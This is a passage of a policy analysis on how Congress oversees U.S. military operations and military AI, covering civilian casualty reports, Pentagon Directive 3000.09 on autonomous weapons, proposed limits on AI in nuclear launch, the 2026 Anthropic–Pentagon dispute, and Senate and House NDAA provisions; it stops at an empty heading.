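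In 2016, President Obama had ordered a similar report on strikes against terrorists outside active war zones, covering the whole government. President Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019. His order (Federal Register, 2019) cited section 1057 as a similar requirement, although that section covers only the military. Congress restored a version of the strike report that December, but only until 2022.

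Congress required more detail in the acts for FY2019, FY2020 and FY2023, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*. The Pentagon must now list each incident, count men, women and children separately, and state whether investigators interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

The Pentagon's counts of civilian deaths have long been far below those of outside monitors. In June 2017 U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, put the number killed by coalition strikes on the Islamic State since 2014 at 484. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, counted 3,800, according to the War Prevention Initiative.

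The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. Singh and Ali (2026) reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged two killed and two injured for 2024. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the death toll from the same Yemen campaign at 224 or more, in at least 30 incidents.

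The two counts are close where the Pentagon has finished its assessments. For the deadliest strike, on the port of Ras Isa, it accepted 80 deaths, and Airwars counted at least 84. Most of the difference between the totals comes from incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted. Fifteen were still under assessment in February 2026, more than nine months after the campaign's last strike for which the Pentagon accepted deaths. Airwars had referred all three of the accepted cases to the military.

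Civilian casualty counts also depend on who is defined as a civilian. The Pentagon counted no civilian casualties in its 2025 strikes on boats that it said belonged to "narco-terrorists". Its counts leave out people who lose their protection by taking part in hostilities, so how it classifies the people on the boats can produce a count of zero.

The 2025 report also has errors. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured near the Yemeni city of Saada, but the text below it reverses the numbers. The totals match the table. The cover's estimate that the report cost about $2,450 to prepare is dated two days before the first of the three strikes, so someone probably reused the previous year's cover.

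The Pentagon also submitted the report late, on August 10, 2026, more than three months after the deadline (Human Rights Watch, 2026). News organizations published it the next day, and the official release came in late August (Zahn, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026). The Nation (2024) complained that the report for 2022 had come out almost a year late, in April 2024.

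Fewer staff now produce these figures. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations* reports that in 2026 the department's inspector general found the department was violating its own policy on civilian harm and the federal laws behind that policy. The next report should cover the war with Iran that began in February 2026, including a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed at least 175 people, most of them children.

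Section 1057 has not visibly restrained anyone. The same reporting duty applied in 2024 and 2025, and the civilian toll rose because the United States fought a much larger air campaign in Yemen. But the report puts on record admissions that few other governments make. The latest one also acknowledges nine more deaths from operations in Iraq and Somalia in 2018. The person killed in Somalia was a teenage boy, and the military reopened his case after civil society groups supplied new information. Members of Congress read the report, and Sen. Reed's office used its figures within days in the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*.

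### Why some reports arrive

Officials met the 90-day deadline for the TIA report in 2003, but the Pentagon has repeatedly missed the yearly deadline for the casualty report. The TIA program would have lost its funding if its report had been late, while a late casualty report carries no penalty. One case cannot prove that the funding threat made the difference, and the TIA report was also a one-time task for a program under criticism.

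Congress got slower results from a fence, which holds back money until a condition is met. In 2018 it told the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon still had not done so in 2021, so Congress withheld a quarter of one FY2022 operating account for the defense secretary's office until 15 days after the policy's release. The department published an action plan in 2022 but did not issue the full policy instruction until December 21, 2023, almost 15 months after that fiscal year ended. The fence may still have sped up the work.

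Congress has also cancelled reports in bulk. *Section 1080 of the FY 2016 NDAA, Public Law 114-92* ended, after two years, the reports that earlier authorization acts required as of April 2015. The next year's act ended another set of recurring defense reports on December 31, 2021. Congress had to exempt any report it wanted to keep. The Section 809 Panel, which Congress created to simplify defense purchasing, wanted to go further and end every reporting duty after five years unless Congress renewed it. The Pentagon would have sent Congress a yearly list of the reports about to expire.

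There is a reasonable case for a general termination date, since officials who must write hundreds of reports have less time for the important ones. But such a date ends the reports nobody reads along with those that reveal something the Pentagon would rather not discuss. A new reporting duty therefore needs its own expiration date and an explicit exemption from general cancellations. There seems to be no regular public tally of which defense reports arrive late or not at all, so Congress mostly learns about a missing report when a committee staffer notices.

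### The covert action model for AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who had worked as a lawyer in the Biden White House, wants to use the covert action law as a model for regulating AI. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), she proposed that the president personally approve high-risk uses of AI by military and intelligence agencies, such as systems that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, or that lead directly to someone's detention.

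Before an agency could use such a tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" describing the tool and naming the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also have to conclude that the tool was lawful and necessary for national security, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Congressional committees would receive notice soon afterward, then continuing updates on serious failures and changes in use. If requiring the president's signature proved too slow, cabinet secretaries could sign instead.

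Deeks expects a signature requirement to change behavior before Congress is notified. Lawyers from several agencies already review draft covert action findings, and she thinks they would do the same for AI. At a December 2023 session for congressional staff, summarized by Brookings, Deeks warned that requiring a human in every decision to use an AI weapon would provoke arguments about the president's power as commander in chief. A rule about who signs a document is harder to challenge on those grounds.

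Her model is stronger than the 48-hour notices in one respect, because someone must accept responsibility before the tool is used. But Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's later book, points out that covert action and war powers notices assume separate, identifiable events. Military AI may run continuously, so Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents to report. Patel also doubts that members and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate the reports.

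One determination could cover a whole type of weapon, so the president would not have to sign one for each attack. But a single signature for a drone might then cover thousands of attacks, and the committees would learn little about any of them unless the updates were detailed. Judging by the casualty reports, such details might come slowly, since the Pentagon was still assessing 15 incidents in Yemen more than nine months after the strikes it has acknowledged.

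Agencies would also have some control over what counted as high-risk. Deeks's general test is whether a tool poses a significant risk of loss of life, or of serious damage to foreign relations if it became known. As with section 395, the agency that wants the tool would estimate the risk. It could also divide a system into parts that each seemed harmless, as TIA's builders could describe their work as one program or sixteen projects. Software that only proposes targets might fall outside Deeks's examples because a human approves each attack, but it should still meet the general test.

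Deeks's outline sets no penalty for using an AI tool without a determination. The covert action law has one, since a companion section forbids spending on an operation without a finding. The same spending ban for AI would make the Antideficiency Act apply and give budget officers a reason to ask for the signed determination. This short addition would probably be the most useful change to the outline.

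Secrecy is a harder problem. Because the Pentagon's casualty figures were public, outsiders could show that they were incomplete. If determinations went only to a few committees in classified form, members who found a problem could not easily tell anyone. Wyden's question about TIA, for example, was answered in closed session. Congress could require unclassified summaries, as it does for civilian casualties, though the military would resist describing weapons whose limits an enemy could exploit.

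The Institute for Law & AI proposes a stricter rule that would require agencies to get Congress's approval before starting any use of AI that Congress has designated as high-risk. The 2003 limit on deploying TIA worked almost the same way, but it was never really tested because Congress ended the program seven months later, before the Pentagon had asked for approval. The limit also had an exception for military operations overseas, which would have let the Pentagon use a weapon abroad without asking Congress.

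## The first laws on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear launch, 2018–2025

The Pentagon approves autonomous weapons itself under Directive 3000.09, and no law enacted through 2025 requires it to ask Congress before using one. The NDAAs for FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026 each required it to tell Congress a little more about those approvals. In the same period, Congress considered banning AI from launching nuclear weapons but adopted a statement of policy instead.

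Congress had begun in August 2018 with the NDAA for FY2019, which created a commission to study AI and national security and required the Pentagon to put one senior official in charge of coordinating its AI work. That month the U.S. government also published a paper explaining the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. A great deal therefore depends on who applies the standard. A person can meet it by assessing an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates on its own, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

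### Two approvals, three signatures each

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed the current version on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office receives requests for review, told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

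Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition approves it in place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the other two officials must approve it again.

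At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or get instructions from an operator. The design must also account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, the services must show that they have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including the enemy's likely countermeasures, and that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They must also have a way to detect when the weapon's surroundings or data change enough to cause failures.

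The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the reviewing officials decide what is acceptable. It sets no numerical limit, such as the one-percent failure rate that Congress chose for cluster munitions.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets;
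- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people;
- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same two provisos;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would include some jammers.

The second exemption covers some weapons that the military has used for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles among those that can already select and attack targets under defined conditions. Their software follows fixed rules that engineers can trace afterward, whereas the behavior of a system trained on data is much harder to predict outside the conditions it was trained for. The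 exemption does not distinguish between the two, so a new defensive gun guided by machine learning would qualify on the same terms as Phalanx.

Exempt weapons must still go through testing, and commanders may not use or modify them for a purpose outside the exemption without the senior approvals. The directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes and fast-track programs, so a service cannot avoid the second review by choosing a faster way to buy. Other testing rules are weaker because they leave that gap open.

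### Where a weapon can slip past the reviewers

The service that wants a weapon decides, at least at first, whether it needs a review. A working group from several Pentagon offices will advise "when requested". Because the classification depends on intended use, two services could classify the same drone differently.

Software updates raise a similar problem. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This rule works well for a missile that changes every five years. But if a company retrains a drone's targeting model every few weeks, someone has to judge each time whether the drone needs a new review, and the directive gives no measure of what counts as a substantial difference.

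A finished weapon bought from a company would probably face only the second review, since the Pentagon would not be developing it. By then, officials could reject the design but would have little chance to shape it.

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the senior reviews. The rules on testing are in a separate part of the directive, which the waiver provision does not mention.

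It is hard to judge how well any of this works, because the Pentagon has said so little about it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which was then seven years old. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. At the end of that year the department still had not confirmed whether any system had gone or was going through the process, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Outsiders cannot tell whether so few reviews are known because there were few such weapons, because the services classified them as exempt, or because the reviews were secret.

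The evidence is better on how programs treat the Pentagon's wider rules for AI, which the directive tells weapon designers to follow. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them weapons, and published the results on October 14, 2026. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps programs apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, which has less authority inside the department than a directive.

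### Congress asks to be told

Representative Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed the first reporting duty as an amendment in June 2023, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023). It became section 251 of the NDAA for FY2024, which requires the defense secretary to brief the armed services and appropriations committees within 30 days of any change to Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons for it, according to *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

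Section 251 requires a briefing only after Directive 3000.09 has changed, and it does not require a public document. By contrast, the 2015 law on interrogation makes the Pentagon publish any revision of the Army manual 30 days before it takes effect. Section 251 also refers only to Directive 3000.09, without the words "or any successor" that Congress added to its later laws, so the Pentagon could argue that a new directive with a different number did not trigger the requirement.

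The second duty is section 1066 of the NDAA for FY2025, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. It requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, with four lists, as the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* sets out:

- weapons that senior officials have approved, with dates;
- weapons that received a waiver, with dates;
- weapons under review;
- weapons that officials did not approve.

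The last list is unusual because the Pentagon rarely has to tell Congress about weapons it turned down. The first report had to cover every earlier period that the defense secretary considered relevant.

None of the four lists in the reports includes where the military sent a weapon, how many it has or whether anyone fired it. DefenseScoop (2024) nevertheless described the reports as covering "approvals and deployments", and the section's title uses similar words. The lists would also omit exempt weapons, which never go through the review. Each report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, but the Pentagon does not have to publish it. The reporting requirement expires in 2029, on the day the last report would be due.

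Section 1061 of the NDAA for FY2026 added the third duty in December 2025. It requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive", including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress put the rule in title 10 of the U.S. Code, with no end date, right after the section on notice of sensitive military operations (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). Section 1061 also expanded the yearly reports to cover legal reviews.

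All three laws depend on a review that none of them requires. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive to drop the senior approvals, it would only have to brief Congress once. The yearly report would then have no approvals or waivers to list. Congress also may not learn when a service decides that its weapon is exempt. The directive requires the acquisition office to make sure that programs document such decisions, once before development and again before fielding, but no law requires those documents to be sent to the committees. Adding them to the yearly report would take one more line, and would probably reveal more than the waiver notices, because a program that can claim an exemption doesn't need a waiver.

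### The steering committee, the assessment team and the missed or unknown deadlines

The FY2026 NDAA also addressed AI beyond weapons. Section 1535 created the AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to prepare the department for very advanced AI. The committee's report must include a strategy with ethical and technical safeguards that keep people making the appropriate decisions. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget. It is required to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans, and his request may do more than the statute to keep the committee going.

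Section 1533 created a team under the department's chief AI officer to write a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethics. The Pentagon must then use the method on every "major" AI system, defined as one with at least 500 users in the department each year, excluding those still in research or testing. Counting users is a poor way to find dangerous tools, because it captures widely used office software but would exclude targeting software used by 60 people at one headquarters.

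Little is public about whether the Pentagon has met these deadlines.

| Duty | Deadline | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on a change to the directive (FY2024, section 251) | 30 days after the change | Not yet triggered as of March 2026. The revision that President Trump ordered in June would trigger it, but no new text appears to be public. |
| First report on approvals and waivers (FY2025, section 1066) | December 31, 2025 | Delivery unconfirmed |
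| Notice of a waiver (FY2026, section 1061) | 30 days after the waiver | No waiver disclosed |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (FY2026, section 1535) | Set up by April 1, 2026. Report by January 31, 2027. | Creation unconfirmed as of June 30, 2026. Report not yet due. |
| Task force on safe test environments for AI (FY2026, section 1534) | Set up by April 1, 2026. Briefing by August 1, 2026. | Unconfirmed |
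| Model assessment team (FY2026, section 1533) | Set up by June 1, 2026. Method by June 1, 2027. Assessments by January 1, 2028. | Creation unconfirmed. The rest not yet due. |
| Security rules for AI contractors (FY2026, section 1513) | Progress update by June 16, 2026 | Unconfirmed |

Congress did not require the Pentagon to tell the public when it reported, so the Pentagon may have met every deadline through letters and private briefings, even where this is unconfirmed. The first report on autonomous weapons, if it arrived, did not change the public record. In late March 2026, almost three months after it was due, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or had already done so.

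### The nuclear launch bill

In April 2023 Senators Edward Markey, Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would have barred federal money for using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or attack targets for such a launch. According to an analysis by Deeks and Waxman that June, the ban would have applied to any nuclear launch, including retaliation after an enemy had struck first.

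American policy already seemed to rule out autonomous launch, and in February 2023 the government had proposed that all states keep "human control and involvement" in critical decisions about using nuclear weapons. The bill would have guarded against a later change in American policy. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A few weeks earlier Congress had enacted a milder version as section 1638 of the NDAA for FY2025. It states as U.S. policy that the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires deliberate human action. The section contains no funding limitation, certification or penalty, so it records Congress's view without giving anyone a way to enforce it, as did the Vietnam-era amendments that urged withdrawal at "the earliest practicable date". It may still help opponents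 of automation inside the government, because an official who proposed automating a launch would have to explain why the proposal contradicted a statute. Nobody is known to have made such a proposal, so the section's effect cannot be measured.

### Tactics or policy

Deeks and Waxman describe how Congress and the president would argue over the Markey bill, and expect similar arguments about other limits on military AI. The president's lawyers would begin with the familiar claim that Congress cannot dictate tactics, including how to fire a weapon.

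Supporters would answer that the bill set policy, because it barred one kind of machine in every war and did not interfere with any particular battle or target. They would repeat the argument that Congress can attach conditions to any weapon it could have refused to build. They could also cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission and let the president order transfers to the military.

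The 1946 act is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because it determined who held the bombs until the president called for them, not what the president could do with them. Deeks and Waxman still think that presidents often overstate their exclusive control of tactics. They argue that Congress probably has significant power over such decisions, perhaps including nuclear launches, but that the limits of this power are unclear because Congress has so seldom used it.

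### Can a president delegate to a machine?

A second objection concerns the chain of command. Presidents' lawyers have long argued that the commander in chief chooses who carries out an order. In 1860 Attorney General Jeremiah Black told President Buchanan that the president had the right to decide "what officer shall perform any particular duty." In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opposed a bill that would have kept American troops from serving under United Nations command, arguing that the president alone picks the people who exercise command in the field.

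Deeks and Waxman expect the executive branch to conclude that the president may choose any actor for a military task, and that the actor therefore need not be human. But a general and a computer differ more than that reasoning implies. An officer holds a position that Congress created, can refuse an unlawful order and can face a court-martial for obeying one, whereas a launch computer is equipment, and Congress decides what equipment the armed forces get. The president's lawyers could reply that the same line of opinions gives the president control over the use of equipment as well as troops.

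Supporters of the bill could answer the objection by arguing that a rule against automated launch would protect the president's authority from being handed to a machine. This argument is good politically but weaker legally, because the president would be the one handing the authority over, and the legal question is whether Congress can prevent that.

Congress often assigns a military decision to a particular official, as when it required the defense secretary to certify transfers from Guantánamo and troop withdrawals from South Korea. But Deeks and Waxman found no law that barred a president from delegating an operational decision. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded in 1981 that Congress can forbid a president to delegate a duty that a statute creates. It also wrote that presidents may arrange in advance for subordinates to act in an emergency, so that the chain of command works quickly.

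The answer therefore depends on where the president's power to launch comes from. If Congress had authorized a war and the president launched nuclear weapons under that law, Congress could insist that the president make the decision personally. If the president were responding to a sudden attack, the power would come directly from the Constitution, and Congress would have a much weaker claim to impose that requirement. This is a problem for the bill's supporters because a sudden attack is also when someone would most want an automated launch.

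### Why a ban on building is safer than a ban on using

The Markey bill was a funding limitation, but Congress cannot use a spending condition to take away a power that the Constitution gives the president. Deeks and Waxman suggest limiting funds earlier, by refusing money to *develop* an autonomous launch system. The dispute would then be about which weapons the country owns, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to create and equip the armed forces. Senator Javits made a similar distinction in 1972, when he doubted that Congress could control a weapon once it was in the arsenal.

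There is also a practical reason to ban development. Deeks and Waxman accept that in a few extreme cases, with the nation's survival at stake, a president might lawfully override a ban on use. Engineers would then have to build a system whose autonomous mode worked only in those cases, and Deeks and Waxman doubt that anyone could match a design to such a vague boundary. A ban on development avoids this problem. It is also easier to enforce, because development takes years and leaves contracts and budget lines that auditors can check, while a committee would learn of a launch only after it was over.

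A development ban could be hard to define, because software that could order a launch might share most of its code with software that tracks incoming missiles or prepares options for the president. A broad ban could stop work on useful warning systems, just as the 1993 ban on research that "could lead to" a small warhead made scientists wary of whole subjects, while a narrow ban could allow the Pentagon to build everything except the final connection.

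### The reply from the White House

The executive branch's best reply is that an attack could leave no one to order retaliation. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could reach Washington within minutes, killing the president and the officials next in line or cutting their communications. An automated system that would still retaliate might deter such an attack, and even people who want Congress to control war usually accept that the president may repel a sudden attack without asking. A president who sets the conditions for retaliation beforehand has also made a decision. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and a machine applying the president's written conditions could be more predictable than a general.

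Government lawyers could extend this reply to a development ban. They could argue that launch software, unlike a new bomb, is a means by which the president gives orders, so refusing to fund the software would amount to regulating command.

The point about sudden attack is a serious problem for any ban on use without exceptions. The comparison with Eisenhower is less convincing, because his commanders could have doubted a false alarm and a machine might not. The argument against a development ban is the weakest part of the reply, because Congress already pays for the satellites, radios and command posts through which presidents give orders, and nobody seriously claims it must buy every one a president requests.

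A court would probably never rule on the constitutional dispute. Deeks and Waxman thought it entirely possible that a president would sign a ban on autonomous nuclear launch, add a signing statement reserving the commander in chief's powers, and announce that the government had no plans for such launches. That would postpone the dispute until Congress tried to limit another decision the military wanted to hand to a machine.

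## The 2026 contest over a binding law

In 2026 Congress came closer than ever to passing a binding law on autonomous weapons. Senators introduced six bills on military AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules drawn from several of them into its FY2027 NDAA. The NDAA then ran into a fight over the war with Iran, and as of early December none of the rules had become law.

### "Any lawful use"

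In January Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. In it, he told officials to add a clause to AI contracts permitting "any lawful use" of the product. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot impose its own limits. The only remaining limits are those in law and Pentagon policy, and almost no statute restricts how the military uses AI.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused such terms. According to Townhall (2026), it objected to mass surveillance and argued that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon rejected the safeguards Anthropic wanted in its contract and signed with a competitor,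 OpenAI. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from its contracts.

Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

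One fair objection to Anthropic's position is that a private company should not decide which lawful weapons the armed forces may use. A limit set by contract is also weak, because the Pentagon can find another supplier. Both points favor having Congress write the rules.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before they had the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn court filing that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven's work, which helped the military fire "over 2,000 munitions" at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

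A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so each target may have received far more attention than that, but the public figures don't show how much. Pentagon policy requires commanders to check the software's suggestions independently, but experts cited by Townhall thought this would be hard to enforce in fast combat. There is no public finding that AI was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. According to Just Security, the latest reporting is that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

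If a person approves each strike, Maven is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 may therefore not apply to the AI the military relied on most in 2026, and the bills that followed dealt mainly with autonomous weapons.

### Six Senate bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first bill in March. Most of the others came in the weeks before the Armed Services Committee drafted its NDAA in June.

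| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | No AI for launching or detonating nuclear weapons or for tracking and targeting people in the United States, and no lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Senior officials must approve "high-consequence" uses of AI and notify Congress. The Pentagon must ask Congress before using fully autonomous weapons. |
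| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Adam Schiff | A named commander must answer for each attack or class of attacks. Operators must be able to shut a weapon down. |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Design, testing and training must help commanders understand and control the weapon. The Pentagon must keep records of targeting decisions. |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Testing and certification throughout a weapon's life, with weapons sorted by how much human judgment they need |
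| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Kelly, Tom Cotton | An assessment of how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it |

Cotton, of Arkansas, is the only Republican among the sponsors, and the WARP Act does not restrict any weapons. The other five bills differ most in how the Pentagon could get around their limits.

Slotkin's bill is the shortest and relies almost entirely on its three bans. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) argues that some decisions are "too consequential for machines to decide". But the defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators would. Unlike most national security waivers, this one includes a requirement that testers can measure. The result would depend heavily on the test conditions, and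 a weapon that met the standard in the desert could fail it in snow. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

The Coons–Reed bill would exempt certain weapons from its reviews, including any that the defense secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided that humans supervise them continuously. The secretary would have to notify Congress, and the exemption would apply if Congress did not object. This procedure resembles the legislative veto the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, so an objection would probably have no legal force unless Congress enacted it as law.

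A bill from Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would require the defense secretary to petition Congress before using or fielding fully autonomous weapons, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* describes the bill as barring "most" such weapons, so it has exceptions too. Congress used the same design in its 1976 ban on aid to Angola, which only a new law could lift. *Chadha* does not affect this design, because the ban stays in place if Congress does nothing. Gillibrand's bill is the strictest of the bills on autonomous weapons and probably the hardest to pass. It would allow delayed notice to Congress of other high-consequence uses if immediate disclosure might endanger national security.

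Schiff's bill has the most detailed testing rules. Test settings would have to include a realistic number of civilians, and the rules would apply however the Pentagon bought the weapon, which closes the gap that lets fast-track programs avoid other testing laws. The bill also provides for detailed records and protects whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo. But one commander could be responsible for a "class of engagements", which might include thousands of attacks.

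### The president orders a new directive

On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it. The law requires it to brief Congress on a change, but not to tell the public.

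The order complicates drafting a statute. The Senate's text would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", along with international law and the rules of engagement. When a law refers to a department's policy, the department can change the law's practical effect by rewriting the policy, as Congress learned with the Army's interrogation manual. If the Pentagon issues its revision before Congress acts, negotiators will have to decide whether to adopt the new review process or preserve the old one.

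### The Senate and House versions

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA by 18 to 9 in the second week of June, according to MeriTalk. The bill's AI rules largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and borrow much from Kelly's. Reed, of Rhode Island, is the committee's senior Democrat. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, so the rules did not have to pass a separate amendment vote. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

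The House committee had approved its own version on June 4 by a vote of 44 to 12. The two versions cover many of the same subjects, but the Senate version would impose most of its rules directly, while the House version would require the Pentagon to write rules.

| Subject | Senate committee text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | The Pentagon must update its directive to cover human responsibility |
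| Stopping a weapon | Operators must have a way to intervene or end the attack, with a fail-safe for manual control | The directive must cover human intervention |
| Records | Weapons must keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets | The directive must cover auditing and tracing |
| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | A program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems |
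| Senior review | Required by law | Left to the directive |
| Nuclear launch | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | No ban reported |

Most of the Senate rules are in section 1647. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, to ensure it is lawful, and to understand the setting in which the weapon operates. The Pentagon would sort weapons into two risk tiers and set the level of human judgment each tier needs. Operators would have to train in questioning and overriding the software's recommendations. Section 1653 would require the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

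The Senate text includes Slotkin's three bans and drops the waiver for autonomous weapons. That is stricter on paper, but the autonomous weapons ban applies only to lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment. The Pentagon would still have a large say in what is appropriate, and if it could set the standard low enough, it would not need a waiver.

The nuclear clause is a clearer advance because the 2024 law on AI and nuclear launch only states a policy, while the Senate text would prohibit using AI for the decision to launch. But the Senate text leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so software could still be used to propose the targets that a president approves under great time pressure.

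Detailed accounts of section 1647 by Just Security and the Arms Control Association mention no funding limitation and no penalty, so as far as they show, the Pentagon would lose no money if a review of an autonomous weapon were missing. The committee does tie money to other requirements. The table of contents reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists four limits on travel money for senior Pentagon offices, including one that lasts until the Air Force delivers a briefing on a laboratory project. Another section withholds money until the Pentagon reports on how it buys software.

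Both the House and Senate texts cover AI used in targeting, but the House's wording seems to reach earlier stages of the work. Section 1524, sponsored by Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which describes Maven well. Other House provisions promote the technology. Section 1089 would order the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to write doctrine for uncrewed systems and require only that it comply with safety and legal requirements. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee placed the directive's update right after a framework for rapidly deploying AI models.

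In July, Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed a separate bill to put human oversight of AI weapons into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill showed that some House Republicans were open to a rule closer to the Senate's.

### How the bill stalled

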